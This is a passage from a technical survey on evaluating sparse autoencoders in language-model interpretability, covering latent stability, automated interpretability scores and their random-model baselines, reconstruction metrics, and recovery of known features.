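| Peng and colleagues | Google text embeddings | 4,096 | 87.0% |
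| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | about 75% |
| Peng and colleagues | Google text embeddings | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, MLP output | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP output | about 131,000 | 30% |

All three studies used a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 and SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents active per input. The models, layers, training data and sparsity settings differed, so size can't be the whole explanation. But Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as they added latents to SAEs on a single model.

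The studies also used different matching rules. Paulo and Belrose required a latent's encoder and decoder directions to match the same partner, while the others compared only decoder directions. The stricter rule should lower Paulo and Belrose's figures somewhat, though none of the studies isolates its effect. Paulo and Belrose got nearly the same results when they let several latents share a partner, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, so requiring a separate partner for each latent seems to matter little.

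Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs diverge as they grow, while Peng and colleagues conclude that larger SAEs recover more stable features. Both descriptions fit Peng and colleagues' figures. As SAE size increased from 512 to 32,768 latents, the share of latents that matched fell from 91.8% to 54.5%, but the number that matched rose from 470 to 17,856. The recovery principle predicts that the number of recovered atoms will grow, but it does not cover the remaining latents.

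Stability also depends on the type of SAE. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, SAEs with the older penalty on total activation had almost no unstable latents, and about 80% of their latents were stable. But these SAEs explained less of the variance in the activations (83% against 89% at similar sparsity). Stability alone is therefore not enough to choose between dictionaries, because a method can be stable by leaving out the features that are hard to identify.

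The disagreement is over whether the latents of a very large SAE are atoms. Peng and colleagues use the latents of their largest SAE as stand-ins for atoms when they analyse the smaller ones, which assumes that those latents are atoms. The choice of random seed also matters most for large SAEs, but Peng and colleagues tested seeds only up to 32,768 latents.

The agreement between two SAEs trained on the same model gives a baseline for comparing different models. If only 42% of latents match between SAEs trained on the same model, a 35% match between two different models is weak evidence that the models differ. The comparison would be more informative if it were restricted to latents that reappear across seeds, and if it used whole subspaces where individual directions are unstable.

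## Measuring whether a unit stands for one thing

A latent can reappear in every training run and still respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call a unit, such as a neuron or a latent, monosemantic if it responds to one property of the input and polysemantic if it responds to several. To measure how monosemantic a unit is, they have to know where in the text the property occurs. A compiled model's labels show this directly, but for a trained model, researchers usually have a language model guess the property and then test the guess.

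### Scoring a unit against a known variable

Suppose "x" occurs at 60 positions in some texts. A unit fires (has an activation above zero) at 40 positions, and 30 of those hold an "x". Precision is the share of the unit's firings that are correct, recall is the share of the "x"s at which it fires, and F1 combines the two:

```
precision = 30/40 = 0.75
recall    = 30/60 = 0.5
F1        = 2 × 0.75 × 0.5 / (0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6
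```

The ten wrong firings count against monosemanticity, but the 30 missed "x"s don't necessarily. A unit that responds only to an "x" at the start of a word still stands for one thing, just one narrower than `is_x`. F1 alone doesn't distinguish these two kinds of error, so it is better to report precision and recall separately.

Mutual information is an alternative that also works for variables with more than two values. It measures how much a unit's activation u reduces uncertainty about a variable v:

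```
I = Σ p(u,v) log₂ [ p(u,v) / (p(u) p(v)) ]
```

The sum runs over all combinations of values, and p is the share of positions at which each combination occurs. If the texts have 200 positions, the unit above carries 0.16 bits of information about whether the token is "x", out of a possible 0.88. A unit that fires everywhere except at an "x" carries all 0.88 bits, although its precision and recall are both zero. A unit that fires only at an "x" gets the same score, which helps when comparing models because a later layer can use either unit.

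But a unit can have high mutual information with one variable without being monosemantic. For example, the scheme of Elhage and colleagues stores two variables in different decimal digits of a single number, which can then carry full information about both. So we also have to check that the unit carries little information about the program's other variables, beyond what they share with the first.

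### Having a language model guess the property

Without labels, researchers use automated interpretability scoring. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the version in SAEBench, a public set of tests for SAEs:

1. Run the model on a large body of text and record the latent's activation at every token.
2. Cut out 29 windows of 21 tokens each: 12 around the strongest activations, 7 chosen with a probability proportional to activation, and 10 at random.
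3. Give a language model 15 of the 19 activating windows, with the activating tokens in brackets, and have it write a short description of when the latent fires.
4. Shuffle the other four activating windows with the ten random ones, and have a language model use the description to predict which windows activate the latent.
5. Compare the predictions with the latent's real activations.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) identifies two dominant systems. In OpenAI's, called simulation, the language model predicts how strongly the latent activates at each token, and the score is based on how well its predictions match the real activations. In the system from the research group EleutherAI, the model only has to detect which passages activate the latent.

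Scores from different set-ups are hard to compare. If the score is the share of windows classified correctly, a model that always predicts "silent" gets 0.71 (10 out of 14) with SAEBench's mix of windows, but 0.5 with equal numbers of active and silent examples. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied the texts, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the descriptions, and their wording. These choices accounted for most of the variation in scores, more than the differences between SAEs that the scores are meant to measure.

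A good latent can also score low because its description is bad. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) examined a latent in a late layer of the language model Pythia-6.9B. All five printed examples for this latent mention Procter & Gamble or its founders, but the automatic description was "short sequences of characters that appear to be fragments of words", and the latent scored only 0.71. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) adapts the scoring methods to leave out the description, so that the scores measure the latent more directly.

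### Missed cases

Interpretability researchers usually use "specificity" to mean that a unit fires only when its property is present. Sensitivity means that it fires whenever the property is present. These correspond roughly to precision and recall, respectively.

Automated scores mostly measure specificity. The description comes from text where the latent fired, and the examples where it didn't fire are usually random text. If a property occurs in one window out of a thousand, ten random windows will almost never include a case that the latent missed. A latent that fires on half of the relevant cases can therefore get a nearly perfect score.

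To measure a latent's sensitivity, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collected 15 short texts that activated it, had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar texts without a description of the latent, and counted how many of the ten activated it. In an SAE with about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, they found 1,347 latents with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that activated on at most a fifth.

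Some of the new texts might have failed to activate their latents because they were poor imitations, so Tian and colleagues showed people 62 of these texts. The judges rated 79% of them indistinguishable from the latent's own examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. One known cause of such failures is absorption, in which a general latent, such as one for mathematics, fails to activate where a more specific one, such as one for algebra, does.

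Average sensitivity fell as SAEs got larger, across seven types of SAE. But these averages exclude rare latents and those that often stopped firing when their examples were shortened. The exclusions removed 51% of latents from SAEs with 65,000 latents and 79% from those with a million, so the averages cover a smaller share of the latents in the larger SAEs.

A latent can also have high sensitivity in this sense but low recall for a program variable. Suppose a latent fires on "x" only at the second position. All of its examples will have an "x" there, and if the new texts follow the same pattern, its sensitivity will be 1. Its recall for `is_x` could still be low, because it misses every "x" at other positions.

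### A language model with specialised neurons

Compiled models have labels but don't process ordinary language. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model whose neurons are easier to interpret than usual. It has five layers and a residual stream of 256 dimensions, and it learned from TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight largest activations at each position:

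```
MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x)),   K = 8
```

The layer's output is a sum of at most eight columns of V_out, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. Researchers can compare this known set of units with those that SAEs and transcoders find, or with the neurons of a smaller dense layer trained to imitate the sparse one. Unlike a compiled model's variables, the neurons have no labels, so researchers still have to infer their meanings.

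Korznikov and colleagues scored 100 random neurons. GPT-4o-mini described the contexts that activated each neuron most strongly, then used the description to predict which of 20 new examples activated the neuron. Half of them did, so random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, smallest | 256 | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the Sparse Transformer | 1,024 | 0.605 |
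| Dense, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192, of which 8 active | 0.866 |

The Sparse Transformer's score has a 95% confidence interval of 0.82 to 0.91, compared with 0.55 to 0.65 for the dense model of equal loss. The Sparse Transformer's score is 43% higher and about three and a half times as far above chance. Most of the gain comes from sparsity rather than width, since a dense model of the same width scores only 0.667.

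The researchers also inspected 20 neurons by hand and found a recognisable concept for each, such as planning verbs, loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. This doesn't test sensitivity. A neuron can be inactive when its concept is present if eight other neurons have larger activations, and a random sample of examples where the neuron is inactive would rarely include such a case. The model's limited subject matter may also make its neurons easier to describe than those of a general language model.

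*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) adds the condition that changing the unit must also change the concept's role in the output, which is similar to the causal condition in Barez and colleagues' definition of a feature. Automated scores don't test this, but Korznikov and colleagues did in separate experiments. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicted "eat" with a probability of 0.98. Setting all but 11 neurons to zero preserved 95% of that probability. Setting a hunger-related neuron to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely.

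### The same scores from random transformers

If these scores measure what a model has learned, they should fall when its weights are random. Heap and colleagues tested this in work later published as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each model:

- the trained model;
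- the model with its weights from before training;
- a model with random weights that match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) and output matrix left in place;
- a control, in which the trained model receives a new random vector every time a token occurs, so that no word has a consistent representation.

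They trained SAEs on 100 million tokens of text and scored 100 random latents from each SAE. They scored mainly by fuzzing, in which a language model receives a description of the latent and a text with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent. The score is the probability that the judge ranks a correct marking above an incorrect one, so chance is again 0.5. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the descriptions and judged the markings.

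The random models scored about as well as the trained ones, while the control scored near chance. The pattern held across model sizes and layers, and for SAEs trained on ten times as much text. Heap and colleagues also list the scores of 16 individual latents for each version of the largest model. These are too few for precise comparisons, but their averages show the same pattern:

| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Score | Token entropy, layers 0–12 | Token entropy, layers 16–28 |
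|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Before training | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Random, embeddings included | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Random, trained embeddings kept | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Control | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Token entropy is 0 if a latent fires on only one token in the vocabulary, and rises as its activation spreads over more tokens. In the later layers of the trained model, latents respond to a wider range of tokens, while most in the random models still respond to one or a few, which makes them easy to describe. One such latent, which fires on "&", scored a perfect 1.0. Among the listed latents from layers 16 to 28, the trained model's averaged 0.79, compared with 0.87 to 0.90 for those from the random models.

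Some latents score high without having a single meaning. A latent in one random model scored 0.92 with a description that listed "core", "literature", "meals" and "fog". Another scored 0.95 with the description "polite expressions of gratitude", although its five printed examples share only the letters "cou", as in "couple". The description may fit examples that aren't printed, but a score this high doesn't guarantee a sensible label.

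A random network can produce such latents because it still treats the same token in a consistent way. If an activation is a sum of a few feature directions, multiplying it by a random matrix R changes the directions but leaves the strengths the same:

```
h   = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + …
R h = x_1 (R W_1) + x_2 (R W_2) + …
```

An SAE can then recover properties of the text that the network never learned. Real transformers also contain nonlinear steps, but in small experiments Heap and colleagues found signs that random MLPs can preserve this structure or even make activations sparser. They did not determine which effect explains the results for whole transformers.

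### Replies to the random-transformer result

Several commenters in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, blamed the scoring method rather than SAEs themselves. Single-token latents are the easiest to describe, so an average score can be high even if a model has nothing more complex. One commenter pointed to an earlier control by Bricken and colleagues, who trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights. They found many single-token latents, could make little sense of the rest, and concluded that training adds structure beyond the distribution of tokens in the data.

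Heap and colleagues' own results support much of this reply. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and still scored well. But this defense of SAEs also implies that the usual average score misses the difference, so a high average alone is not evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned.

The scores do carry some information within a trained model. Gerasimov and colleagues found 4.5 times as many perfect scores among GPT-2 latents that reappeared across seeds as among those that rarely did. The share of reproducible latents also fell sharply in their randomly initialised GPT-2, so combining the score with reproducibility is a better test than using either alone.

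Randomness in the SAE, not only in the model, can go undetected. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs with some components frozen at random values and found that their latents scored nearly as well as those of fully trained SAEs. Even when the encoder was frozen, which fixes the pattern of inputs that activates each latent, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activations, using images whose contents people had already labelled. Scores based on matching latents to the labels distinguished the trained SAEs from both controls, while several other metrics did not distinguish them from at least one control. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares the effect of changing a labelled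 group of features with the effect of changing a random group of the same size from the same layers.

A comparison with a compiled model also needs a randomly initialized control, even though the program supplies labels. Any transformer whose embeddings distinguish the letters contains something like `tokens:x` before training, and it may also contain something close to `frac_prevs`. If its attention weights are small and it attends only to the current and earlier positions, it gives those positions nearly equal weight, and so averages over them much as the compiled program does. A linear readout might then recover the fraction of "x"s from an untrained model.

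### Similar scores, different features

The score measures how well a description predicts a unit's firing, so high scores in two models don't show that the models share a feature. For example, a latent for "&" in one model and a latent for "vegetables" in another can both score above 0.95.

Even identical descriptions don't show that two units stand for the same thing. Suppose a unit in one model fires on every "x" at an odd position, and a unit in another fires on every "x" at an even position. A language model could describe both as "the letter x", even though they never fire on the same token, and both descriptions would score well if "x" is rare in the random examples.

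The opposite can also happen, with a model representing a variable perfectly in units that score badly. Suppose a sorting model stores a number's place in the list, from 0 to 5, as a binary code in three units:

```
place = 4·u_1 + 2·u_2 + u_3
```

The unit u_3 fires for places 1, 3 and 5. If all six places are equally common, its precision for "place 3" is 1/3 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.5. None of the three units has an F1 above 0.67 for any single place. Each unit also carries at most 1 bit about the place, out of a possible 2.58 bits, but the three units together determine it exactly.

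Simply changing the axes can have a similar effect. Rotating the `is_x` and `frac_prevs` axes by 45 degrees, and adjusting the weights that read and write them, leaves the model's outputs unchanged. One of the new coordinates is then

```
(is_x + frac_prevs) / √2
```

On the input x, a, c, x, it has the values 1.41, 0.35, 0.24 and 1.06. It fires at all four positions, so its precision for "x" is only 0.5, compared with 1 for the original `is_x` coordinate. No information is lost, because a linear readout of the two new coordinates still recovers `is_x` exactly. To find out whether a second model contains a program variable, one should therefore score a readout from many units together, and use single-unit scores only to judge how easy those units are to interpret.

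## Measuring how well a dictionary rebuilds a model's activations

Scores for single latents don't show how much a dictionary leaves out. A dictionary of ten perfectly monosemantic latents could miss nearly everything a model represents. Researchers therefore also measure how closely the whole dictionary rebuilds the activations, how many latents it uses on each input, and how well the model works when the rebuilt activations replace the originals.

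### Error, sparsity and loss

A model with large activations has large reconstruction errors even if its dictionary is good. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, correct for this by dividing the squared error by the error of always predicting the mean activation x̄:

```
NMSE = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖²
explained variance = 1 − NMSE
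```

The normalised mean squared error (NMSE), also called the fraction of variance unexplained, is 0 for perfect reconstruction and 1 for a dictionary that does no better than always predicting the mean activation.

L0 is the average number of active latents per input. Gao and colleagues set it directly with a TopK SAE, which keeps only the k largest activations. Error depends heavily on k and on the size of the dictionary, so it is hard to interpret without both numbers. According to the formula they fitted to SAEs on GPT-4, an SAE with 32,768 latents and 32 active has an NMSE of about 0.47. Using 32 times as many latents lowers it to 0.36, and using 128 active latents instead of 32 lowers it to 0.39.

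Reconstruction error also weights all variance equally, whether or not the model uses it. For example, if the four letters and five positions in the compiled `frac_prevs` model are equally common, then after the first MLP layer the letter dimensions have a total variance of 0.75, the index dimensions 0.8, and `is_x` 0.1875. A dictionary that rebuilds everything except `is_x`, which it replaces with its average of 1/4, has an NMSE of only 0.11, but it makes the model output 1/4 at every position, whatever the input. A dictionary that instead replaces the four letter dimensions with their averages has an NMSE of 0.43 but leaves the output unchanged, because no later layer uses those dimensions.

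Loss recovered measures the effect on the model directly. It compares the model's loss (its average prediction error) with the rebuilt activations to its loss when the layer's activations are all zero. If the loss is 3.0 for the intact model, 10.0 with the layer zeroed and 3.35 with the rebuilt activations, then

```
loss recovered = (L_zero − L_rebuilt) / (L_zero − L_intact)
               = (10.0 − 3.35) / (10.0 − 3.0) = 0.95
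```

This score makes the dictionary look better than it is. If the loss is the usual negative log probability, an increase of 0.35 means the model typically gives the correct next token about 30% less probability. The score is high mainly because zeroing the layer raises the loss so much. If we instead used the mean activation and the loss rose only to 5.0, the same dictionary would score 0.83.

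Gao and colleagues built an SAE with 16 million latents that recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by the zeroing standard. But when the SAE's reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. They prefer this comparison, although it requires knowing how loss falls with training compute for that family of models.

### Description length

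Low error and low L0 together are not enough to choose a dictionary, because a dictionary with a separate latent for every activation would score perfectly on both and reveal no structure.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, take the size of the dictionary into account by treating an SAE as a code for sending activations to someone else. For each active latent, the sender has to specify which latent it is and how strong it is. With D latents and B bits for each strength, the description length per activation is at most about

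```
DL = L0 × (B + log₂ D)
```

A researcher decides how much error is acceptable, then picks the SAE with the shortest description among those within that limit. Doubling the dictionary adds one bit per active latent, so a wider dictionary shortens the description only if it reduces L0 enough to offset those bits.

For an SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, 65 active and 7 bits per strength, the description takes 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 original numbers at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider a dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. They give its description length as 13,993 bits, but they seem to have multiplied 7 by log₂ D (1,999) instead of adding them. Adding them gives 2,006 bits, so the ordinary SAE still has the shortest description, but by a smaller margin. The comparison also favors the SAE because it explains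 only 93% of the variance, while the other two descriptions are exact.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, using SAEs with equal error. The SAE with the shortest description had latents that looked like pen strokes. Narrower SAEs with more active latents learned small patches, and wider, sparser ones learned almost whole digits.

Description length can also discourage unnecessary splitting. Suppose properties A and B each occur on 10% of inputs, independently. Adding a latent for "A and B together" lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19, which improves sparsity. But the average number of bits needed to specify which latents are active rises from 0.94 to 0.95. If A and B occur together on 8% of inputs instead, the extra latent lowers the average from 0.94 bits to 0.69, so it is worth adding.

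The shortest description still need not match the program. Like the penalty on total activation, it favours a single latent for `is_x` and `tokens:x`.

### Perfect reconstruction with the wrong directions

Reconstruction can be perfect even if none of the directions is right. Choose any 14 directions at right angles in the compiled model's residual stream, and make them the columns of a matrix R. For every activation x,

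```
x = R (Rᵀ x)
```

The dictionary therefore has an NMSE of 0 and recovers all of the loss, however far we rotate it from the program's own axes. (An SAE's activations can't be negative, so it would need each direction and its opposite.)

Sparsity rules out most of these rotations, because an activation that uses a few of the program's axes usually uses nearly all the rotated ones. But it does not always favour the true directions. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, trained SAEs on a model with two pairs of features in a plane. We can think of them as two colours and two shapes:

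```
red  = (1, 0)       circle = (0, 1)
blue = (−1, 0)      square = (0, −1)
```

Each input had one colour and one shape. The SAEs mostly learned the four diagonals, such as "red circle", instead of the four features.

The penalty on total activation explains why. If red has strength a and circle has strength b, the total activation is a + b for the true dictionary and √2 times the larger of a and b for the diagonal one. Both dictionaries rebuild the activations exactly, and both generally use two latents. If a and b vary uniformly and independently between 0 and 1, the average total is 1 for the true dictionary and 0.94 for the diagonal one, so training favours the wrong dictionary.

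When Anders and colleagues made 75% of inputs contain only one feature, SAEs found the true directions more often, but still not reliably. For these inputs, the same calculation gives the true dictionary the smaller average total (0.63 against 0.77), so the remaining failures probably come from training reaching a worse solution. Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to do better with more colours and shapes, because each combination would then be much rarer than its parts.

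### Recovering known artificial features

Larger artificial datasets show how often SAEs that reconstruct activations well also learn the correct features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents, so their settings matched the data.

When some features were much more common than others, explained variance did not distinguish the best SAE from the rest. All four types explained 71% of the variance, but the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

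*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses more realistic data. Its standard test has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and others can occur only when a more general feature is present. The SAEs have 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results, the best reconstruction and the best features came from different methods. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested parts of the dictionary to work on their own, learned the best features but reconstructed poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs, which subtract each latent's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed best but learned poor features. As they put the same features into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. They conclude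 that matching pursuit was exploiting accidental overlaps between directions.

The best SAE detected the true features with an average F1 of about 0.88, while linear classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974. The activations therefore contained information about the features that a linear readout could use but the SAEs failed to isolate.

The limited number of latents may itself create a conflict between reconstructing activations and recovering the true features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes an "oracle" for this dataset, which has the true directions and activations of the first 4,096 features. It recovers those features perfectly by definition, but it can't rebuild anything that the other 12,288 contribute. An SAE that mixed some of those other features into its latents could have a lower error than the oracle.

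But reconstruction is not uninformative. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also ran its four types of SAE on SynthSAEBench, and with 20 active latents the two measures ranked them in the same order:

| Type of SAE | Explained variance | Average best cosine with true features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

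Matryoshka SAEs rank last here, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that they had the best features. The two papers used different training settings and averaged recovery differently, so it is unclear which type is best. SAEs with similar explained variance can also differ in recovery. With 100 active latents, the JumpReLU SAE explained 88.9% of the variance, about as much as the TopK SAE in the table, but its average best cosine was only 0.499.

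### Recovering known neurons in a language model

The Sparse Transformer allows the same kind of test on ordinary text, because each MLP layer's output is a sum of at most eight known vectors. Korznikov and colleagues trained two dictionaries on layer 2: an SAE, which took the layer's output and reconstructed it, and a transcoder, which predicted the output from the layer's input. Both had 8,192 latents with eight active, the same numbers as the layer, so either could in principle have found the exact vectors.

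For each true output vector u_i, the researchers found the closest learned direction r_j, then averaged:

```
mean best cosine = average over i of [ max over j of cos(u_i, r_j) ]
```

The SAE had an NMSE of 0.038 and a mean best cosine of 0.465, which corresponds to an angle of about 62 degrees. The transcoder had an NMSE of 0.010 and a mean best cosine of 0.709, or about 45 degrees. By a rough calculation, 8,192 random directions in the layer's 256 dimensions would have a mean best cosine of about 0.24. The SAE therefore matched the true directions better than chance, but it explained 96% of the variance with directions that were mostly far from them.

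The transcoder's lower error doesn't explain its better recovery. When the transcoder used a Matryoshka design in further runs, its NMSE rose to 0.036, the same as the ordinary SAE's in repeated runs, but its mean best cosine was still 0.559, compared with 0.464 for the SAE.

A small example shows why predicting the output constrains the directions more. Suppose a layer reads two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and has two neurons with output vectors v₁ and v₂ of length 1 at right angles:

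```
y = ReLU(x₁) v₁ + ReLU(x₂) v₂
```

An SAE can replace v₁ and v₂ with the rotated directions (v₁ + v₂)/√2 and (v₁ − v₂)/√2, plus the negative of the second. Its reconstruction is still perfect, because each activation it needs is a linear function of y with negative values set to zero.

A transcoder has to compute the same activations from x₁ and x₂. The latent for (v₁ + v₂)/√2 needs the activation

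```
(ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂)) / √2
```

When x₁ is positive, this must rise with x₂ if x₂ is also positive, but not depend on x₂ if x₂ is negative. A single latent that applies one threshold to a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ can't do both. The rotated dictionary therefore causes errors for the transcoder but not for the SAE. The true vectors v₁ and v₂ cause no errors for either.

Korznikov and colleagues found that the transcoder recovered the vectors better whether 4, 8 or 16 latents were active, and also with two other ways of enforcing sparsity. But in every version, each latent applies a threshold to a linear function of the input, just as the layer's neurons do. The transcoder's advantage could be smaller for a computation with a different form, such as attention.

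### Dictionaries with random parts

Researchers usually don't know a language model's true features, but they can check whether a dictionary does better than one that couldn't have learned them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compared trained SAEs with three restricted versions. In the first, the decoder directions stayed fixed at random values. In the second, training could change the decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In the third, the encoder directions stayed fixed.

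The table gives results for one type of SAE, BatchTopK, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and 160 active. Detection measures how accurately a single latent identifies a concept, such as a text's language, where guessing gives 0.5. Editing measures how well changing latents alters one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without altering others.

| Version | Explained variance | Detection | Editing |
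|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random decoder, adjustable | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder, fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder, fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's conclusion that the restricted versions match fully trained SAEs is roughly fair for detection, and for editing with the adjustable decoder, but not for reconstruction. The SAE with fixed random directions left 43% of the variance unexplained, nearly three times as much as the trained one. Across models, layers and types of SAE, the trained version was significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, at detection in 21 and at editing in 20. Of these three measures, reconstruction most reliably separated learned dictionaries from random ones.

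The adjustable version is also less random than it sounds, because a direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that point. This is closer than the SAE came, on average, to the Sparse Transformer's true vectors. When the researchers required a cosine of 0.95, which limits the cosine with such a feature to about 0.31, explained variance fell to 0.69 but the editing score was still 0.68. So the editing test does seem easy to pass without well-aligned directions.

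### Dictionaries built from known variables

Random dictionaries give a lower reference point for a score. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) provides an upper one by building a dictionary from labels. The paper studies GPT-2 Small on the kind of sentence Sun and Toneva used, in which John and Mary go to the store and John gives something to Mary. Three attributes describe each sentence: the name that should come next (Mary), the repeated name (John), and which of the two appears first.

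The feature vector for an attribute's value is the average activation for sentences with that value, minus the overall average:

```
u(next = Mary) = average of a when next = Mary − average of a
â = average of a + u(next) + u(repeated) + u(order)
```

They tested whether a dictionary's reconstructions â are sufficient for the task by putting them into the model and comparing its preference for the correct name with its usual preference. They also tested whether the reconstructions are necessary by removing them and leaving only the average and the reconstruction error. If the model could still do the task, the error would contain information the dictionary missed.

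SAEs trained on these sentences did well on both tests, while SAEs trained on general web text did not. The researchers then tried to change a name inside the model by swapping just two latents. The oldest type of SAE was much worse at this than the supervised dictionary, but newer types, especially TopK, were competitive. In a 2024 version of the paper, the researchers had concluded that SAEs fell short of supervised dictionaries. They also reported that when two attributes mattered to the task, SAEs tended to learn only the one with larger activations, as one would expect from a squared-error loss.

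Makelov and colleagues also found that fixing the decoder at random values made editing significantly worse. This agrees with *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, where the editing score on Gemma 2 2B fell from 0.72 to 0.55. Editing scores can distinguish a dictionary with fixed random directions from a trained SAE, although the version with adjustable directions scored as well as the trained SAE.

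*SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) extended supervised dictionaries to new tasks and to models as large as Gemma 2 2B by automatically finding where a model processes each attribute. It also let the strength of each feature vary, since some attributes are not simply on or off.

A program's variables can supply the labels for such a dictionary in any model that runs on the same inputs. But when a variable's vector is computed by averaging, it also includes other variables that occur with it. In the finished `frac_prevs` activations, the vector for "the token is x" has a value of 0.75 along `is_x` and 0.34 along `frac_prevs`, because the current token counts towards the fraction. This is less of a problem for Makelov and colleagues' attributes, which could vary separately.

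### Numbers that need a common baseline

NMSE has the same scale in every model, but it is harder to lower in some models than in others. Gao and colleagues found that, with the same number of latents active, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents in total to reach the same error. The number of dimensions also matters, since 160 active latents can cover a larger share of a space with 2,304 dimensions than of one with 4,096.

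*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* contains the figures needed to correct for this. With 160 active latents and 32 latents per dimension, its BatchTopK SAEs explained 85.2% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B and 80.5% in Llama 3 8B. With fixed decoder directions drawn evenly from all possible directions, the figures were 43.0% and 26.8%. The share of the remaining variance that training accounts for is

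```
Gemma:  (0.852 − 0.430) / (1 − 0.430) = 0.74
Llama:  (0.805 − 0.268) / (1 − 0.268) = 0.73
```

Nearly all of the apparent difference between the models disappears.

| Measure | What a comparison between models needs |
|---|---|
| NMSE | a random dictionary with the same settings in each model |
| L0 | similar error, and the number of dimensions |
| increase in loss | the same text, divided into the same tokens |
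| loss recovered | the increase in loss as well, because zeroing harms some models more |
| description length | the same error limit and number of bits per strength |
| mean best cosine | a random dictionary with the same numbers of latents and dimensions |
| F1 for a known variable | the same inputs |
| sufficiency and editing | the same task, and a supervised dictionary in each model |

The increase in loss and the F1 for a known variable can therefore be compared directly under these conditions, even if the models differ in width and the dictionaries in sparsity. Cosines can't be compared directly between models of different widths, because random directions come closer to a target in fewer dimensions. The closest of 8,192 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.24 with the target in 256 dimensions, but only about 0.08 in 2,304. As with the effective feature count, it is safest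 to use the same dictionary settings wherever possible.

A random baseline doesn't correct for differences in how models encode a variable. Suppose two sorting models store a number's place in the list, from 0 to 5, and all six places are equally common. If the first model stores the place as a one-hot code and the second as a single number, its variance is 0.83 in the first and 2.92 in the second. Losing the same variable therefore adds 3.5 times as much squared error in the second model. To compare dictionaries for a program variable, it is better to measure how accurately it can be read from each model's rebuilt activations.

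## Deciding that two latents are the same feature

The latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are identified only by number, and training puts them in no particular order, so latent 12 in one SAE need not correspond to latent 12 in another. To match latents across SAEs, a researcher needs a score for how alike two latents are and a rule for turning a table of scores into matches.

Deciding whether two latents are the same feature is easiest when both dictionaries describe the same layer of the same model, because their directions then lie in one space. Usually the dictionaries are two SAEs trained with different random seeds, but one can instead be the list of program variables in a compressed Tracr model, with the columns of W (scaled to length 1) as its directions. The same scores and rules then measure whether an SAE has recovered the variables.

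### Three similarity scores

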